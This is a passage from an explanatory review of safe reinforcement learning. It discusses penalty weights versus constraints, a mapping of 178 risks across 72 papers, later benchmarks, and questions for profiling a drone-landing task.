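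Suppose the reward is 1 per step at the base and λ per step in either region. If λ is below 1, the robot alternates between the base and a region, so it spends half of its time in the regions instead of the required two thirds. If λ is above 1, it settles in one region permanently. If λ is 1, every step earns the same reward, so all policies earn the same total. Giving the two regions different weights only makes the robot never visit one of them.

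Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. The agent learns a good policy for every value of the multipliers and keeps updating the multipliers during operation, after training has ended. On the four routes, the robot would take C while λ is below 20 and B while it is above. An average trip on C raises λ four times as much as a trip on B lowers it, so the robot takes C on about one trip in five, which is the best mix. The oscillation that makes the Lagrangian method awkward in training produces the right behaviour here. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1 if some policy can meet them all with some margin. The average reward also comes close to the best possible, and smaller update steps narrow the gap. The guarantee covers one long period of operation, so it would not help a designer who has to certify a single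 fixed policy.

A fixed weight can fail more badly if the agent cannot mix policies. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, with x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6. If a penalty of c × sin x replaces the limit, the minimum is at x = π/2 for any weight c below 1, which violates the limit, and at x = 0 for any c above 1, which is more cautious than necessary. No weight makes π/6 a minimum, even one tied with other values of x. The ramp that Geibel and Wysotzki's search could never find is another such case.

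A fixed multiplier works if the best allowed policy is also the only best policy for some λ. With a limit of 0.05 on expected cost, the best allowed policy is C, and any λ below 20 selects it. With a limit of 0, the best allowed policy is B, and any λ above 20 selects it. Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty can also be enough when nothing is random and the agent can avoid failure.

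Skalse and Abate note that a designer who wants one particular policy can find a Markov reward that makes it optimal, as long as the policy does not randomise or change over time. For example, a reward of 1 for taking route D and 0 for the others makes route D optimal. But the designer then has to know which policy is best before training starts. Agents in complex tasks rarely find the optimal policy, so Skalse and Abate prefer to require a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones.

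Experiments support both views to some extent. When Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to squat without dropping too low, a standard algorithm with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe and performed about as well as their constrained method. But the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. For the drone, the standard algorithm with penalties earned a higher return but was less safe, and raising the penalties made its training unstable.

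## What 72 papers treated as dangerous

The encodings can lead to different decisions about the same problem, so it matters which ones researchers use. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found no general definition of risk in the literature on safe reinforcement learning, so they tried to derive one from what published papers had treated as risky. Their study is a systematic mapping, a kind of review that sorts papers into categories and counts them without pooling their results. It covers January 2017 to August 2022 and includes work from finance, engineering and medicine as well as AI. They screened 418 papers, kept 72, and coded 178 separate risks in them.

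The papers average about 2.5 risks each. A paper that tests its method on several tasks can contribute several risks, so the counts do not show what share of papers used a given encoding.

### Three kinds of risk at one hole

The mapping distinguishes domain risk, policy risk and exploration risk, and the open hatch in the hospital corridor can involve all three. A slippery floor makes falling through the hatch a domain risk, and a robot that does not yet know where the hatch is faces an exploration risk.

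A policy risk comes from the actions that the policy may select. Suppose the floor is dry and the robot has the hole's location, but its policy sometimes picks a random direction. The robot can then drive into the hole even though nothing in the corridor is random. A different policy would remove the danger.

The hospital would respond differently to each. It could dry the floor, stop the robot from choosing random moves near the hatch, or give the robot a map.

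### States, costs and randomness

The most common type of risk was the hazard state, with 36 cases, followed by 32 "death states", which are error states in the terminology used here. The totals in this table are simple sums of the mapping's counts, arranged under the three encodings:

| Encoding | Types in the mapping | Risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Hazard states 36, death states 32 | 68 | 38% |
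| Cost signal or limit | Constraints 20, costs 16 | 36 | 20% |
| Randomness | Random transitions 22, variance 10 | 32 | 18% |
| No clear place | Pollution 6, adversary 5, all other types 31 | 42 | 24% |

Pollution and adversaries don't clearly fit any one category, because these labels describe the harm or who causes it, and a designer could represent either as randomness, error states or costs.

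The order in the table depends heavily on which row the hazard states are counted in. A painted circle in Safety Gym is a hazard state, but the agent receives it as a cost of 1 per step. If all 36 hazard states moved to the second row, costs and limits would lead with 72 risks, and states and randomness would have 32 each, even though the tasks would be the same.

The categories and coding are also the authors' own, and some choices are debatable, such as citing the distributional safety critic under randomness and the island task with human warnings under error states. The counts are good evidence that researchers often think of danger as a situation to avoid, but much weaker evidence about which mathematics they use to make the agent avoid it.

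### The agent is usually the victim

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also recorded where each risk came from and whom it mainly harmed. Of the 178 risks, 151 came from the environment, 16 from other actors and 11 from the agent itself. The agent was the main victim of 148 risks and other actors of 10. The remaining 20 were in neither group.

The typical danger in these papers is harm to the agent itself, as in the staircase example, where the robot gets hurt. Few of the risks involve damage done by the agent, as in the broken-bottles task or the waiting room, where the robot runs over people's feet.

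Some of this imbalance may come from the simulators. In a driving simulation, a pedestrian may be just an object that ends the run when the car touches it. The simulator records only the car's lost reward, so a coder could reasonably count the car as the victim. The mapping therefore probably understates how many researchers were worried about people.

### Certain dangers and very rare ones

For 112 of the 178 risks, the harm was certain to follow the action that triggered it. Taken literally, this means that none of those 112 can be a domain risk, because the action could not have turned out better. At most 66 risks, or 37%, could then involve bad luck that remains after the agent has learned. For the others, the agent mainly has to find out which action causes the harm and stop taking it.

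The researchers coded none of the risks in the 72 papers as very rare. This reflects the limits of experiments more than the dangers that exist in the world, because measuring rare dangers takes a great many test runs.

How rare a danger is also depends on what one counts. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a simulated car can drive through a belt of dangerous squares, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.012. The direct route crosses twelve of them, so the chance of a crash on the way is

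1 − 0.988¹² ≈ 0.135

A coder would record a danger of 1.2% when looking at single actions and 13.5% when looking at whole trips. The direct route has an expected return of 169.4, compared with 164 for a safe detour, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the direct route.

The experiment also shows what research can miss when most of the dangers it studies are certain. Agents had between 1 and 400 observations of the dangerous squares. One risk-averse agent used a single best estimate of the crash probability. With 67 observations it still drove through the belt, which is not surprising, because that many observations contain fewer than one crash on average. With 90 it crossed in 73% of the random seeds, and it was safe only with 167 or more. Another agent applied the same rule to a set of crash probabilities that the data had not ruled out, and it was safe at every number of observations.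 If each dangerous square had always caused a crash, the first agent would have learned of the danger from one observation, and the two agents would have been hard to tell apart.

### The missing worst case

None of the 72 papers used a worst-case criterion, although it is one of the four groups in García and Fernández's classification. Much of the work on Heger's idea probably continues under the name of robust reinforcement learning, which plans for the worst of several possible models. A review of safe reinforcement learning can easily miss papers that use that name. Kushwaha and colleagues mention robust reinforcement learning as a related area that shares some techniques with safe reinforcement learning but addresses uncertainty instead of explicit constraints. *A Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2026), a preprint without peer review, also puts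 "robust" and "safe" methods in separate classes.

### What counts as danger in different fields

The mapping's examples of risk range from news that may affect a company's operations to a robot's collision and a number of failed landings. A trader and a roboticist may both say "risk" and mean quite different quantities. The examples that Kushwaha and colleagues collect from several fields show how much this varies, even within one field:

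| Field | Must not happen at any step | Should be unlikely over a run | Should not be too bad in the worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A dose above the maximum | The patient's death | Severe side effects |
| Power grids | Voltage outside its permitted range | A blackout | Large-scale instability |
| Finance | No example given | Bankruptcy | Losses on a portfolio |
| Robotics | Torque above the motor's limit | A fall | Accumulated collision risk |

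These are a survey's illustrations, not counts, so they do not show which form is most common in each field. They suggest why representing danger as randomness suits finance so well. An investor's harm is lost money, and money is also the reward, so a criterion that penalises unlucky returns already penalises the harm. In medicine, a reward for fast recovery may omit a side effect, which someone then has to mark as a failure or measure as a cost.

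The preprint on dynamic risk assessment recommends a similar division, with risk-sensitive methods for portfolios and constrained methods for medical dosing and self-driving cars. This recommendation does not show that researchers in those fields follow it.

### The same hazards in later benchmarks

A count of published risks gives extra weight to popular test tasks. If ten papers use the same benchmark, its hazards can enter the count ten times, although nobody has identified a new danger. This matters because many of the tasks are toy problems. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark based on industrial planning problems, describes most standard environments as simplified tasks with minimal realism or constraints. According to *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that must rely on camera images, the hazards in earlier environments either stand still or move along fixed paths.

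Papers published after the period covered by the mapping still use these tasks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests its algorithm on Safety-Gymnasium, where a violation means touching or displacing a hazard, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses the same suite, with a cost of 1 for each collision or each step above the speed limit. It sets each task's cost limit according to its difficulty, because a single limit would be trivial to meet in the simple tasks and impossible in the complex ones. Like Safety Gym's limit of 25, these limits serve to compare algorithms.

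The newer benchmark *CRAX* has five types of constraint: hitting obstacles or entering hazard regions, moving too fast, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb, and leaving the permitted area. One coder might record these as five hazard states and another as five cost signals. Either way, the cost follows directly from where the robot is or how it moves, much like the 112 certain risks in the mapping.

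### Whether the pattern has changed

Surveys since 2022 give the impression that constraints have become the main approach. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues called the constrained criterion a prevalent approach, and Kushwaha and colleagues call constrained MDPs the prevalent formalism in the April 2026 version of their survey. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces safe reinforcement learning through hard constraints, cost budgets and safety requirements, though its chapter also covers risk-sensitive methods.

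Constraints and costs made up only 20% of the risks in the mapping, but this does not show a shift, because the surveys describe how researchers formulate the optimisation problem, while the mapping counts what the agent has to avoid. The same paper could fit both descriptions, since an algorithm for constrained MDPs can limit visits to hazard states. Nobody appears to have repeated the count with the same categories on later papers, so it is unknown whether the proportions have changed.

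The mapping's period ended in August 2022, so it leaves out a lot of later work. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (2026) reviews a neighbouring subject, the testing of learned agents, and 57% of the papers it covers appeared in 2023 and 2024. The largest gap in the mapping is probably language models, because its period ended more than a year before Safe RLHF. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts the later literature on language models by the established categories of reinforcement learning and finds that research is concentrated in a few of them. Those categories cover reinforcement learning in general, so the paper does not fill the gap in the count of risks.

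A single paper could noticeably change the figures on who causes harm. The labellers in Safe RLHF used 14 categories of harm. In each, the agent's own answer is the source of the harm, and the victim is usually a person. If a coder recorded each category as a separate risk, the number of risks caused by the agent would rise from 11 to 25. This sensitivity is a reason to treat the small numbers in the mapping with caution and to expect a new count to look different.

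### Questions to ask before training

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest questions for profiling a task, and three of them can be applied to a drone learning to land on a marked pad.

An agent that can't always carry out its actions as intended faces a domain risk. A gust can push the drone sideways while it descends, so the same command sometimes lands it on the pad and sometimes beside it. The designer has to include gusts in the transition probabilities, or the drone will learn to land only in still air.

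A drone's sensors may be inaccurate. If the height sensor reads half a metre too high over wet grass, the drone will hit the ground while the sensor still shows half a metre to descend. Being more cautious about gusts would not prevent this, but a second sensor might.

The system must never land on a person, so the designer can make that an error state. The operator may accept a few hard landings that scratch the frame, so a cost signal with a limit suits those better. One task can need all three encodings (randomness, error states and costs), and the designer finds this out only by asking about each cause of harm separately.

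The answers to the questions depend on who gives them. Someone who has never flown a drone over wet grass will probably say that the sensor is accurate. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) gives designers a more structured procedure, adapted from a hazard analysis method that engineers use for complex systems. The paper applies it to a drone that navigates and lands by itself, and reports that it revealed ways a loss could occur that standard evaluations can miss. Unlike a plain list of questions, the procedure also includes measures of how much of the safety-relevant behaviour the tests have covered. The paper acknowledges that the procedure cannot give formal guarantees for an arbitrary neural network.
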